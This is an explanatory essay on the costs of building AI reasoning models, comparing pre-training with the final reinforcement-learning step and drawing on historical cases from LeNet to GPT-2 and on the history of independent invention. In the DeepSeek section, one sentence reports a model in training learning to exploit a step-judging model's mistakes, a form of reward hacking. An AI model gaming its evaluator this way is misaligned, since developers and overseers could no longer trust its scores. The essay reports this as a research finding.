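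Part of MiMo's pre-training data also came from existing reasoning models. Its developers had these models solve mathematics and programming problems, then trained MiMo on the solutions. Synthetic answers made up about 10% of the data in the last stage of pre-training. Counting all of pre-training separately from all of RL would therefore miss that some of what counts as a base model in 2025 was the product of somebody else's last step in 2024.

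### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

DeepSeek spent time on two ideas more elaborate than rewarding only the final answer, even though that approach looks obvious. One was to reward each step of the reasoning, but the researchers found it difficult to define a step and to tell whether a given step was correct. Human labelling would not scale, and when a second model judged the steps, the model in training learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

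The other idea was to adapt AlphaGo's tree search so that the model would explore many partial answers and pursue the promising ones. Text can continue in far more ways at each step than a game of Go, so the researchers capped the search, but it could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The search also relied on a model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and they couldn't train that model well enough. Epoch AI also notes that attempts to improve reasoning with tree search had only modest success before developers turned to plain RL.

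DeepSeek's researchers were careful not to claim that either idea is hopeless. But they had capable base models by then and good reasons to try both methods, and neither worked well enough. By the standard US courts use for inventions, these failures are evidence that the last step was harder than a description of the finished method suggests. The evidence is limited because we don't know how many people or months the failed attempts took. There may also have been other failed attempts, since papers usually leave them out, as Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

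### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

How much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the base model depends partly on what RL does. RL may make the model reliably use a reasoning ability it already has, which fits Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling, or it may teach the model something new.

DeepSeek's researchers support both views. They conclude that base models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable check on the answers and enough compute. But they also write that a model given the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became much more frequent after step 8,000, when the model would often stop and reconsider what it had written.

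A model can start writing differently without gaining a new ability, and the base model may have picked up the habit from its data. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers accept that it may have learned from those models indirectly. Partly to address this objection, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have copied a reasoning model. Its improvement suggests that RL can produce longer and better reasoning without such examples, but doesn't show whether the model could already have solved the same problems on a lucky attempt.

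Researchers test for lucky attempts with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 47% of the time, and in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. If RL raises that chance to 80%, the ability will seem to appear from almost nothing when the model is tested with a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the success rate rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, so a tester may conclude that the model had the ability all along.

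Xiaomi's researchers used pass@k, following a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, because they thought single attempts underestimate what a base model could learn to do. MiMo's base model beat a 32-billion-parameter model on this measure at every k they tested, and it also did better after RL. This result is consistent with RL drawing on what the base model can occasionally do, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

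A DeepSeek result seems to point the other way, but it tests majority voting rather than pass@k. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 9.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with one answer each, and only 13.4% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. They concluded that repeated sampling can't replace the ability to backtrack and correct mistakes. But if 5 of the 64 answers are correct and 20 agree on the same wrong one, the vote gives a wrong answer even though pass@64 would count the problem as solved.

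The dispute is partly about words, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time can be described as having the ability or lacking it. RL can fairly be credited with raising that rate to 80%, which makes an enormous difference to anyone who wants the problem solved. But the 1% matters more than it seems to when estimating costs, because RL has little to reward without it. If RL only draws out abilities the base model already has, most of the work on reasoning took place in pre-training, and the total cost was high even though the last step was cheap. If RL can build abilities that the base model never shows, a weaker base model might have been enough, and the total would have been lower. The evidence from DeepSeek and Xiaomi fits the first view better, at least for runs as short as theirs.

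### How to charge a shared cost

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 for more than reasoning. The same base model also supports an ordinary chatbot that translates, writes and programs, so we should count some, but not all, of its pre-training as work behind reasoning.

Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of work and supports two capabilities, chat and reasoning. The last step takes 2 more units for chat and 5 more for reasoning, for a total of 107.

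| Pre-training charged to each | Chat | Reasoning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 102 | 105 | 207 |
| None of it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Half of it | 52 | 55 | 107 |

Only the equal split gives shares that add up to the compute the developer used. For DeepSeek, it assigns reasoning half of V3's compute, about 1.39 million GPU-hours, plus the 147,000 for R1, so about 90% of the work on reasoning came before the last step. If we assign all of V3's compute to reasoning, the figure is 95%. The result doesn't depend much on how we divide V3's compute. We would have to divide it equally among 19 capabilities before reasoning's share fell to the 147,000 GPU-hours of the last step.

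Splitting the base model's compute equally among the capabilities that use it is reasonable bookkeeping, but no developer ever has to supply the resulting amount. A developer that already has V3 still needs 147,000 GPU-hours to get reasoning. One that has the chips, data and methods but no base model still needs about 2.9 million, even if reasoning is the only capability it wants. Sharing does reduce the compute needed for the next capability, provided it can use the same base model. Patel and Besiroglu disagreed about whether agents can.

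### The last step has grown

Patel's 1% fits the first reasoning models better than their successors. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies trends in AI computing, estimated in October 2025 that RL had added about 1% to the training cost of the first ones. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL as o1, which by the same estimate would have added about 10%. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that RL had used as much compute as pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

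Smaller developers were also using more compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the RL stage of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, as using 512 GPUs for three weeks. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as R1-Zero used.

No leading developer appears to have published RL's share of training compute for a model released in 2026. If Ord was right about how close the others were, RL may now take about half, but this is a guess based on one company's chart and one outsider's judgment.

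DeepSeek reached 77.9% on a high-school contest with only 101,000 GPU-hours, and the later growth in RL compute doesn't change that. Developers went on to use more RL because it kept improving the results and took little compute compared with pre-training. The size of the last step therefore depends on the standard a capability has to meet. It can be small for the first working version and become one of the largest uses of compute by the time the model is good enough for harder work.

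Ord also argues that much of the cost has moved from training to use. He found that in the first reasoning models, RL somewhat improved answers of a given length, but most of the gain came from letting the models write much longer answers, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. The developer pays for RL once but pays for the longer answers every time somebody uses the model. DeepSeek's own tests show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. The 147,000 GPU-hours used to create R1 don't include the computing needed to run it.

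Epoch AI doubts that the shift will last. Developers can often save on inference by spending more on training, for example by training a smaller model on more data, and Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that they do best when they spend roughly similar amounts on each. Developers can also use correct longer answers to train their next model, as they did for MiMo. Epoch AI expected these effects to roughly cancel out, but called this a speculative guess based on very little data about reasoning models.

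## Did earlier AI milestones become easy in the same way?

Reasoning models are too new for anyone to have rebuilt them with a later decade's tools, but researchers have rebuilt several older milestones this way. These reruns help separate two reasons why a solved problem gets easier: people already know the method, and the inputs (chips, data and software) have become cheap. The difference matters for forecasting because forecasters can often extrapolate the price of chips but not a method that nobody has found.

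### Reading digits in 1989 and 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues published a neural network that read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Researchers had built simple neural networks since the late 1950s. But according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* by Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, they had no good way to train a network with more than one adjustable layer. Two papers from 1986 showed that backpropagation could do this by measuring the error in the network's output and working backwards to adjust each layer in turn. LeCun's last step was to use backpropagation on a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.

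Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network in 2022 from the published description. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, while his copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original images seem to have been lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same 16 × 16 pixels, using 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. LeCun's network misread 5.00% of its test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 4.09%. That difference probably reflects the substitute images and a few details he had to guess, not the faster hardware.

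Karpathy then added later methods one after another, without enlarging the network.

| Change, on top of those above it | Passes through the training data | Test error | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Modern formula for scoring errors in training | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the network (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Copies of the images shifted by up to a pixel | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
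| Dropout and a simpler neuron (ReLU) | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Karpathy credited it with most of the last gain, because changing the neurons alone had done little. The worsening in the second row is small enough to be chance.

He also trained the network on about seven times as many digits. The error fell from 4.09% to 2.74% with the 1989 method, and from 1.59% to 1.25%, or 24 misread digits, with the modern methods. Switching to the modern methods therefore removed more than half of the mistakes on either dataset, while adding data removed about a third with the 1989 method and about a fifth with the modern ones.

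Somebody who knew these methods in 1989 could therefore have cut the errors by about 60% on LeCun's own workstation. The four modified runs in the table would have taken about three and a half weeks there, if training time grows in proportion to the number of passes. On the laptop they take about 12 minutes. Faster computers make methods easier to find as well as to run, since a researcher who waits 90 seconds for each result can try many ideas that fail. Karpathy, for example, tried a small version of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and couldn't match the older kind of network.

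But he was choosing from methods that had already worked elsewhere, which the researchers of 1989 could not do. He also ran out of methods to choose from. He concluded that he would soon have needed a bigger computer, and that several of the best-known later inventions help only in much larger networks.

### AlexNet, ImageNet and graphics chips

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a larger network, AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It was a convolutional network like LeCun's, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters where his had 9,760, and it learned from 1.2 million images. In that year's ImageNet image-recognition competition, the right answer was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

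Better ideas alone could not have produced AlexNet in 1989. Judging by the number of multiplications, a single pass through its 1.2 million training images would have taken LeCun's workstation more than 600 years.

The labelled images were also missing. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford began work on ImageNet in 2006, which Hsu says went against conventional wisdom. She finished it in 2009 by paying gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label pictures from the web. Until shortly before then, labelled collections had typically held tens of thousands of images. The computing power came from graphics chips, which became much easier to program for other purposes when Nvidia released its CUDA software in 2007.

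With these in place, one graduate student could take the last step. Krizhevsky had already written code that trained a convolutional network on a graphics chip, using a much smaller set of images. In 2011 Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the code to run on several chips, then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. One training run took five to six days.

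Hsu's account also includes cases where the method or the data was present without the other, and neither did much alone. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory's convolutional network, DanNet, won four image recognition contests after training on graphics chips. It used smaller datasets, and most researchers carried on as before. Teams in the first two years of the ImageNet competition had the large dataset, but their best programs improved only marginally. These cases aren't a clean experiment, because DanNet's limited influence may reflect how much attention people paid to each contest.

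*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports how much some of AlexNet's new methods contributed. Spreading a larger network over two chips lowered the error on the five-guess test by 1.2 percentage points, a way of normalising the neurons' outputs lowered it by another 1.2, and overlapping the regions that the network summarises lowered it by 0.3. These figures come from different versions of the test and can't strictly be added, but their total of 2.7 points is well short of the 10.9 by which AlexNet beat the runner-up.

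Other methods mattered because they made a network of that size trainable. In a test on small images, a network with ReLU neurons learned six times faster than one with the older kind, and the researchers wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older kind. Without dropout and altered copies of the images, the network largely memorised its training set. When Karpathy added these same tools to a tiny network from 1989, it read digits somewhat better, but in 2012, with enough data and computing power, they changed the field. The researchers expected that they could improve their results further "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

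AlexNet's result soon became easy to reproduce. By 2018, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai and two collaborators had needed 18 minutes and about $40 of rented computing to train a network with less than half AlexNet's error. They used 128 graphics chips, a better network design and software that handled most of the low-level programming Krizhevsky had done himself.

### From Go to mathematics

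Go has up to 361 possible moves per turn, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who was ahead. The best programs before 2015 estimated this by playing many partly random games from a position to see who tended to win. They played about as well as strong amateurs.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this kind of search. One picked out promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the 361 points on the board. The other estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end. Both were convolutional networks that treated the board as an image, so AlphaGo built on the advances behind AlexNet. DeepMind trained the move network on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games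 to one.

AlphaZero followed in late 2017. It used a single method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without human games. It was also simpler than AlphaGo, because DeepMind had found out which parts it could remove. Someone who learns about AlphaZero first may not realise that DeepMind began with a more complicated design.

The recipe was short, but running it took a lot of computation. DeepMind used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games. Facebook then built its own version with about 2,000 GPUs running for two weeks. In 2019 David Wu's program KataGo became stronger than Facebook's after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, about a fiftieth of the computation. Cheaper chips can explain little of this reduction because the two projects were so close in time. Wu had a working method to start from and found ways to improve it.

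Erdil warned Patel that language models might not lead to agents, and gave the example of AlphaZero, whose approach had not carried over well to mathematics. Patel pointed out that AI systems had also learned to play StarCraft well, a strategy game that requires pursuing a goal over a meaningful stretch of time. Erdil agreed, but said the game was a very specific, narrow environment.

Part of the problem was that mathematics lacks a fixed set of legal moves and an automatic way to determine success, both of which the rules of a board game like Go provide. Someone writing a proof can put almost anything on the next line, and there is no automatic way to check a proof written in ordinary language.

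DeepMind had found substitutes for both by July 2024, nine months before the conversation with Patel. Its system AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A language model proposed the steps, and a version of AlphaZero's learning procedure reinforced the ones that led to finished proofs. For practice material, DeepMind had another language model translate about a million problems into Lean. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

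Erdil was right about AlphaZero alone, but the same kind of learning did work on mathematics once DeepMind combined it with a language model and a proof checker. Anyone who thought in 2017 that AlphaZero lacked only a few additions would have been right in a sense, but the additions took more than six years.

AlphaProof's approach led at the Olympiad for only a year. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. These models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and did not use Lean. An AI system could therefore do well at the Olympiad without a formal proof checker, although in mid-2024 it would have been reasonable to think it needed one. By early 2026, language models were also producing new proofs for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

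### What it costs to retrain GPT-2

GPT-2, introduced in February 2019, was OpenAI's first language model to write fairly convincing passages of text. OpenAI built it mostly by scaling up its model from the year before, using about ten times as many parameters and a large new collection of web pages. Training the largest version took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which at $8 per chip per hour would cost about $43,000.

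In July 2024, Karpathy used his program llm.c to reproduce the largest GPT-2, keeping close to the original design. The run took 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $672. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) describes a run with a newer program, nanochat, that took 3.04 hours and cost about $73 on the same kind of machine. The resulting model slightly outscored GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

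Karpathy credited better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but didn't say how much each contributed. We can estimate a rough split from rental prices. OpenAI's 32 chips would have cost $256 an hour, while eight H100s cost about $24 an hour and have roughly twice the peak speed, according to the manufacturers' figures. The same peak computing power had therefore become about 20 times cheaper. That leaves a factor of about 30 for everything else, including software that keeps the chips busier, better training methods and better text. Both factors are imprecise because rental prices depend on more than the cost of the chips, but both are clearly large.

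Karpathy's two reruns support the same conclusion. Between July 2024 and January 2026, the training time fell to about an eighth on the same hardware, although he judged the two models by different tests.

It kept falling after that, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* page records where each gain came from.

| Date (2026) | Hours on eight H100s | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
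| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | More text per training step |
| 4 March | 2.02 | A different dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes found by an automated research program |

At $24 an hour, the last run in the table cost about $43, a thousandth of what OpenAI's run cost. RepoPilot, a site with machine-written summaries of software projects, lists a further improvement, to 1.65 hours, on 14 March. Scores near the threshold vary a little from run to run. When Karpathy repeated the 4 March run seven times, three of the models scored below GPT-2, although the average was just above it.

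The largest single gain came from changing the dataset. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before another contributor found that ClimbMix worked. Anyone can now copy the change by downloading the files. The change doesn't fit neatly under either known methods or cheap inputs, because Nvidia had to build the dataset and someone had to discover that it worked.

These figures also leave out much of what made GPT-2 hard to build. Even in 2019, a well-funded laboratory could easily afford $43,000, so the price of the final run can't have been what kept others from building it first. OpenAI had to guess that a larger model trained on more web pages would be worth having, and pay for the experiments that led there. Karpathy knew before he started that a model of about that size would reach the score he wanted, so he didn't have to repeat that search. The cost of a rerun therefore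 shows how far the cost of training has fallen, but doesn't include what the original search cost.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with a method it had already used in 2019, and doing so took about 1.8% as much compute as pre-training. In the 2019 work, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 by reinforcement learning on human preferences. It learned to continue stories in a requested style, but when they trained it to summarise articles, it mostly copied whole sentences. The human judges seem to have rewarded copying because it was an easy way to stay accurate, so the weakness of GPT-2 was not the only problem. But less than three years later, with a base model more than 200 times as large, the same technique produced the forerunner of ChatGPT.

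A small percentage can also be a large amount of computation. The last step in training InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days, which is small only compared with training GPT-3. Karpathy's run of January 2026 trained a GPT-2-class model from scratch with 4.3 × 10^19 operations, or about half a petaflop/s-day. The InstructGPT step used about 130 times as much.

The *nanochat* software also covers the later stages, so users can train a GPT-2-class model for about $50 and chat with it in a web page like ChatGPT's. Karpathy compares this to talking to a kindergartener. The method is now easy to use and the computing is cheap, but the chatbot is still poor because the base model is weak.

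### Errors made in advance

Some AI capabilities arrived later than researchers forecast and others arrived earlier, so these examples don't show that capabilities are always harder to reach than they look.

Computer vision is the best-known case of too much optimism. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a memo called *The Summer Vision Project*, proposing to use the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". In July the computer was to pick out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August it would move on to harder objects, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a program that named objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

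Papert's plan was more modest than the version people often retell, in which MIT would solve vision in a summer. He had divided the work into parts that people could do separately, and he started with simple shapes. But the plan was still far too optimistic. AlexNet came 46 years later, and even with five guesses per photograph it got about one in seven wrong. The MIT group lacked the data, the chips and any good way to train a network with several layers, and in 1966 they had no way of knowing they would need them.

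With Go, by contrast, an expert underestimated how quickly computers would improve. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. AlphaGo did it in less than two years. The first two ImageNet competitions would also have misled a forecaster, because the small gains between them gave little sign that the error rate was about to fall by 11 percentage points. According to Hsu, veteran computer vision researchers weren't convinced even when Krizhevsky presented the result.

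An unsolved problem may take longer than forecast, as the 1966 plan suggests, or less time, as Go suggests. It would help to know in advance which kind of problem one is facing.

Erdil's partial answer to Patel was that people could have expected complex reasoning to be less difficult than it seemed, because so many AI milestones since 1950, including chess and Go, had already involved it. On this view, what people find hard is a bad guide to what is hard for machines, and what machines have already done is a better one. This fits the cases above fairly well, since computers were playing chess decades before they could reliably name the objects in a photograph. But Erdil said this in April 2025, when reasoning models already existed, so hindsight may have shaped his rule too.

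## Why do some simple steps come late even when the parts are ready?

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet three years after Fei-Fei Li finished ImageNet and five years after Nvidia released CUDA. If the last step usually comes that soon after the parts are ready, a forecaster who can see that a capability's parts are ready should expect the capability soon. Sociologists and historians have argued about a similar claim for a century, and their evidence is mixed.

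### Inventors who arrive together

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed for a telephone patent. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases, in which people independently made the same invention or discovery at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

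The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person makes them independently, and that only those made once need special explanation. He pointed to the scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and were made again by other people.

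*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), by the Stanford patent scholar Mark Lemley, extends the argument to the most famous inventions. Robert Fulton gets the credit for the steamboat, but one history Lemley cites describes eight inventors. Lemley thinks inventors come up with the same thing at about the same time because they respond to the same demand, know the same science and build on the same earlier steps. They also react to the same changes in supply. If batteries suddenly became much cheaper and longer-lasting, many people would start making portable versions of things that had needed a power outlet.

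In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson say that Lemley got his facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. But his general argument could still hold even if several of his examples are wrong.

If two people file for the same invention on the same day, the search for it had probably not been going on for long. Suppose n teams are looking for a step, and each finds it at a constant rate of r per year. On average, the first success takes 1/(nr) years and the second comes 1/((n − 1)r) years later. With 20 teams and a rate of 0.1, the first takes six months and the second a little over six months more. The gap between the first two successes is therefore a rough guide to how long the first one took.

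However, we can't tell from the gap why the search began when it did. The last part may have just become available, or people may have just become interested in a problem whose parts had been ready for centuries. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem, so having all the parts ready isn't enough.

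The lists also have a selection problem. If people could have made something in 1500 but nobody thought of it until 1800, it appears on a list of coincidences only if two people happened to think of it in 1800, and even then the list would omit the 300-year delay. Another reason the lists contain few long gaps between finders is that most other inventors stop looking once the first one publishes.

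Researchers can avoid part of this problem by starting with all the discoveries in a field and counting how many were made independently more than once. The economist Matt Clancy reviews such counts in *How common is independent discovery?*, an article in his newsletter New Things Under the Sun. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before publishing, Hill and Stein (2020) found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of mathematicians and scientists implies a similar figure, about 2.5% of projects. If a discoverer had dropped an idea and somebody else had a 2–3% chance of finding it each year, the probability that it would still be undiscovered 20 years later would be 54% to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

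Clancy warns that the yearly chance may not stay constant, and that these figures treat all ideas alike. Independent discovery seems to be much more common for ideas that people know will be important. A major AI capability is that kind of idea, so we probably can't infer much about it from the low averages.

Independent parties now claim the same invention much less often. The US patent office used to open a case called an interference when this happened. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, estimate that interferences fell from 2.71% of patents in 1864–1901 to 0.05% in 1998–2014. Changes in procedure may account for some of the decline, but they think the main reason is that inventors have spread out over a growing range of problems.

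Leading AI developers have instead worked on the same ideas at the same time. On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies released reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5. Both companies had found that they could reward final answers and do without tree search. But both knew about OpenAI's o1, which may have prompted their work.

### The bicycle

Some inventions arrived long after someone could have made them, which is evidence against the idea that the last step comes quickly once the parts are ready. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, asked why the bicycle wasn't invented until the 1800s, even though it needed no scientific background.

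People had long wanted a vehicle that did not need horses. In the early 1400s the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described one that the driver would power by pulling on a loop of rope. In 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam listed the advantages of such a vehicle, including healthy exercise. Inventors built several, and one reportedly reached six miles an hour in 1774. All of these were four-wheeled carriages, probably too heavy to be practical.

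Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, also started with four-wheeled carriages. But in 1817 he built a two-wheeled machine for a single rider, who sat astride it and pushed off the ground with his feet. It had a wooden frame and iron tyres, and Drais got it up to 12 miles an hour.

Drais's machine doesn't seem to have needed any part that was new in 1817, and people had already shown interest by building mechanical carriages. They lacked the idea for it. Crawford suggests that inventors had been trying to build a mechanical carriage when they should have been trying to build a mechanical horse, though he can't explain why they took so long to switch.

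A bicycle that many people would want to ride took longer. Drais's machine was a fad that faded after a year or two. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to its weight and clumsiness and a shortage of hard roads. Crawford gives roads less importance, because they mostly improved after bicycles became common, partly at cyclists' request. By the 1860s French makers were attaching pedals to the front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a faster bicycle needed a bigger wheel, which led to the dangerous penny-farthing. John Starley's successful chain-driven bicycle followed in 1885 and John Dunlop's inflatable tyre in 1888.

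Crawford thinks that light, precise chains and gears probably required late nineteenth-century metalworking, and that inflatable tyres were crucial. If he is right, a practical bicycle had to wait for these parts, though a rideable toy could have been built earlier if someone had thought of it. Pedals are harder to explain, since they could have been fitted to Drais's wheels but took about four decades to catch on.

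### Looms, suitcases and flags

The flying shuttle is a clearer case of a missing idea. In 1733 John Kay sped up weaving by adding what the historian Anton Howes calls "some wood and some string". People had been weaving for about 5,000 years, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Kay had no special skill or scientific knowledge. Howes argues that people often don't innovate because it has never occurred to them to do so.

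Demand is the better explanation for the wheeled suitcase. Quartz's *20 inventions that should have existed centuries earlier* points out that for most of history, travellers who owned heavy luggage had porters, servants or slaves to carry it, so the people who might have paid for wheels had little need for them. Air travel created many passengers who carried their own bags. Transatlantic jet flights began in 1958, and Bernard Sadow's patent for a suitcase on wheels dates from 1970. That gap is 12 years, not the 23 that Quartz says still need explaining. Sadow's design left room for improvement. It had four small wheels and a strap to pull it by, and the upright kind with a long handle came in 1987, from an airline pilot named Robert Plath.

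Sometimes a simple step seems late because we overlook a part that was missing. Crawford was once surprised that navies had no flexible system of flag signals until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and admirals badly needed to communicate. Then he read an essay by Howes, who pointed out that sailors needed telescopes to make out the details of distant flags. Ships began carrying telescopes much later than flags, so the delay was far shorter than it had seemed.

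Cases like this helped change Crawford's mind. In a later essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, he argues that we should start counting the delay only when an invention is both technically possible and commercially viable. Even then, somebody has to get the idea, find the time and money, and work through the failures. He considers a delay of many years normal for recent inventions, several decades for those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries for earlier ones. He is no longer surprised by how long the bicycle took, and he calls the wheeled suitcase a niche product. He couldn't immediately think of any delay that his model fails to explain.

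One of his readers objected that social and cultural restrictions could explain any delay, which makes the model hard to refute. The criticism is fair, because when an invention comes late, one can nearly always find a part, a market or an attitude that was missing. To test the model, someone would have to decide what an invention needs before looking at when it arrived.

Brian Potter, who writes about construction and industry, came closer to such a test by having the AI model Claude estimate the earliest feasible date for a wide range of inventions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most could not have come much earlier than they did. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines became available around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Exceptions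 that came long after they were feasible include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

Potter's survey improves on the lists of coincidences because an invention doesn't need two inventors to be included. It still leaves out anything that people could make today but haven't thought of. Claude also knew how each invention worked, and may have assumed that the invention required the parts its inventor used. Marginal Revolution describes the Wrights as only just behind the earliest date, although they were about 15 years behind. That is a short time in the history of invention, but an error that large would make a forecast of AI agents useless.

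### Asking a model to show its work

Chain-of-thought prompting, one of Aschenbrenner's examples of unhobbling, requires no change to the model. The user only adds an instruction to work step by step, or a few worked examples. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and the best-known paper on the technique, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, appeared 20 months later, in January 2022. In one of their tests, eight worked examples with the reasoning written out raised the score of Google's largest model on school mathematics problems from about 18% to 57%. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same problems from about 10% to 41%.

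Other people had found the trick sooner. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, reported that a character could solve arithmetic problems if told to explain each step. In a February 2021 paper, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell recommended prompts that break a problem into steps. That November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google trained models to write their intermediate results on a "scratchpad". DeepMind researchers had already trained a model to write out its reasoning on algebra problems in 2017, with modest results.

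Wei and colleagues found that the technique helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. GPT-3, the first widely known model of that size, had 175 billion and already existed in 2020. However, the versions of GPT-3 that produced the best results in 2022 had received extra training to follow instructions, so the technique would probably have helped the original model less. Access was also limited, because OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021.

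GPT-3's weakness at arithmetic was well known, so lack of demand can't explain the delay. Hobbyists had the idea within a couple of months, but researchers took longer to treat it as more than a curiosity and measure how well it worked. We can therefore date the last step to 2020 or 2022. A forecaster would use the earlier date to study when somebody first gets a capability to work, and the later date to study when it becomes widely useful.

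### From GPT-4 to o1

Patel based his doubts about computer use partly on a similar delay. He counted two years between GPT-4 and o1, and argued that even an idea as simple as training a model on checkable problems had taken that long to work out. He admitted that it was "hilariously arrogant" to call reasoning models easy, given the engineering, debugging and discarded ideas behind them.

The interval was actually 18 months, from 14 March 2023 to 12 September 2024. The delay is a quarter shorter as a result, but this hardly affects the argument. A bigger difficulty is deciding when to start and stop counting.

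OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, about 25 months before it released o1. But GPT-4 may not have been a good enough base, because it was slow and expensive to run, which is a serious drawback for RL. OpenAI released a faster and cheaper model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. It hasn't disclosed which model it built o1 from, but if reasoning needed something like GPT-4o, the delay was only about four months. The main idea may also have been working long before customers could use it. In November 2023, Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and later reports linked Q* to o1.

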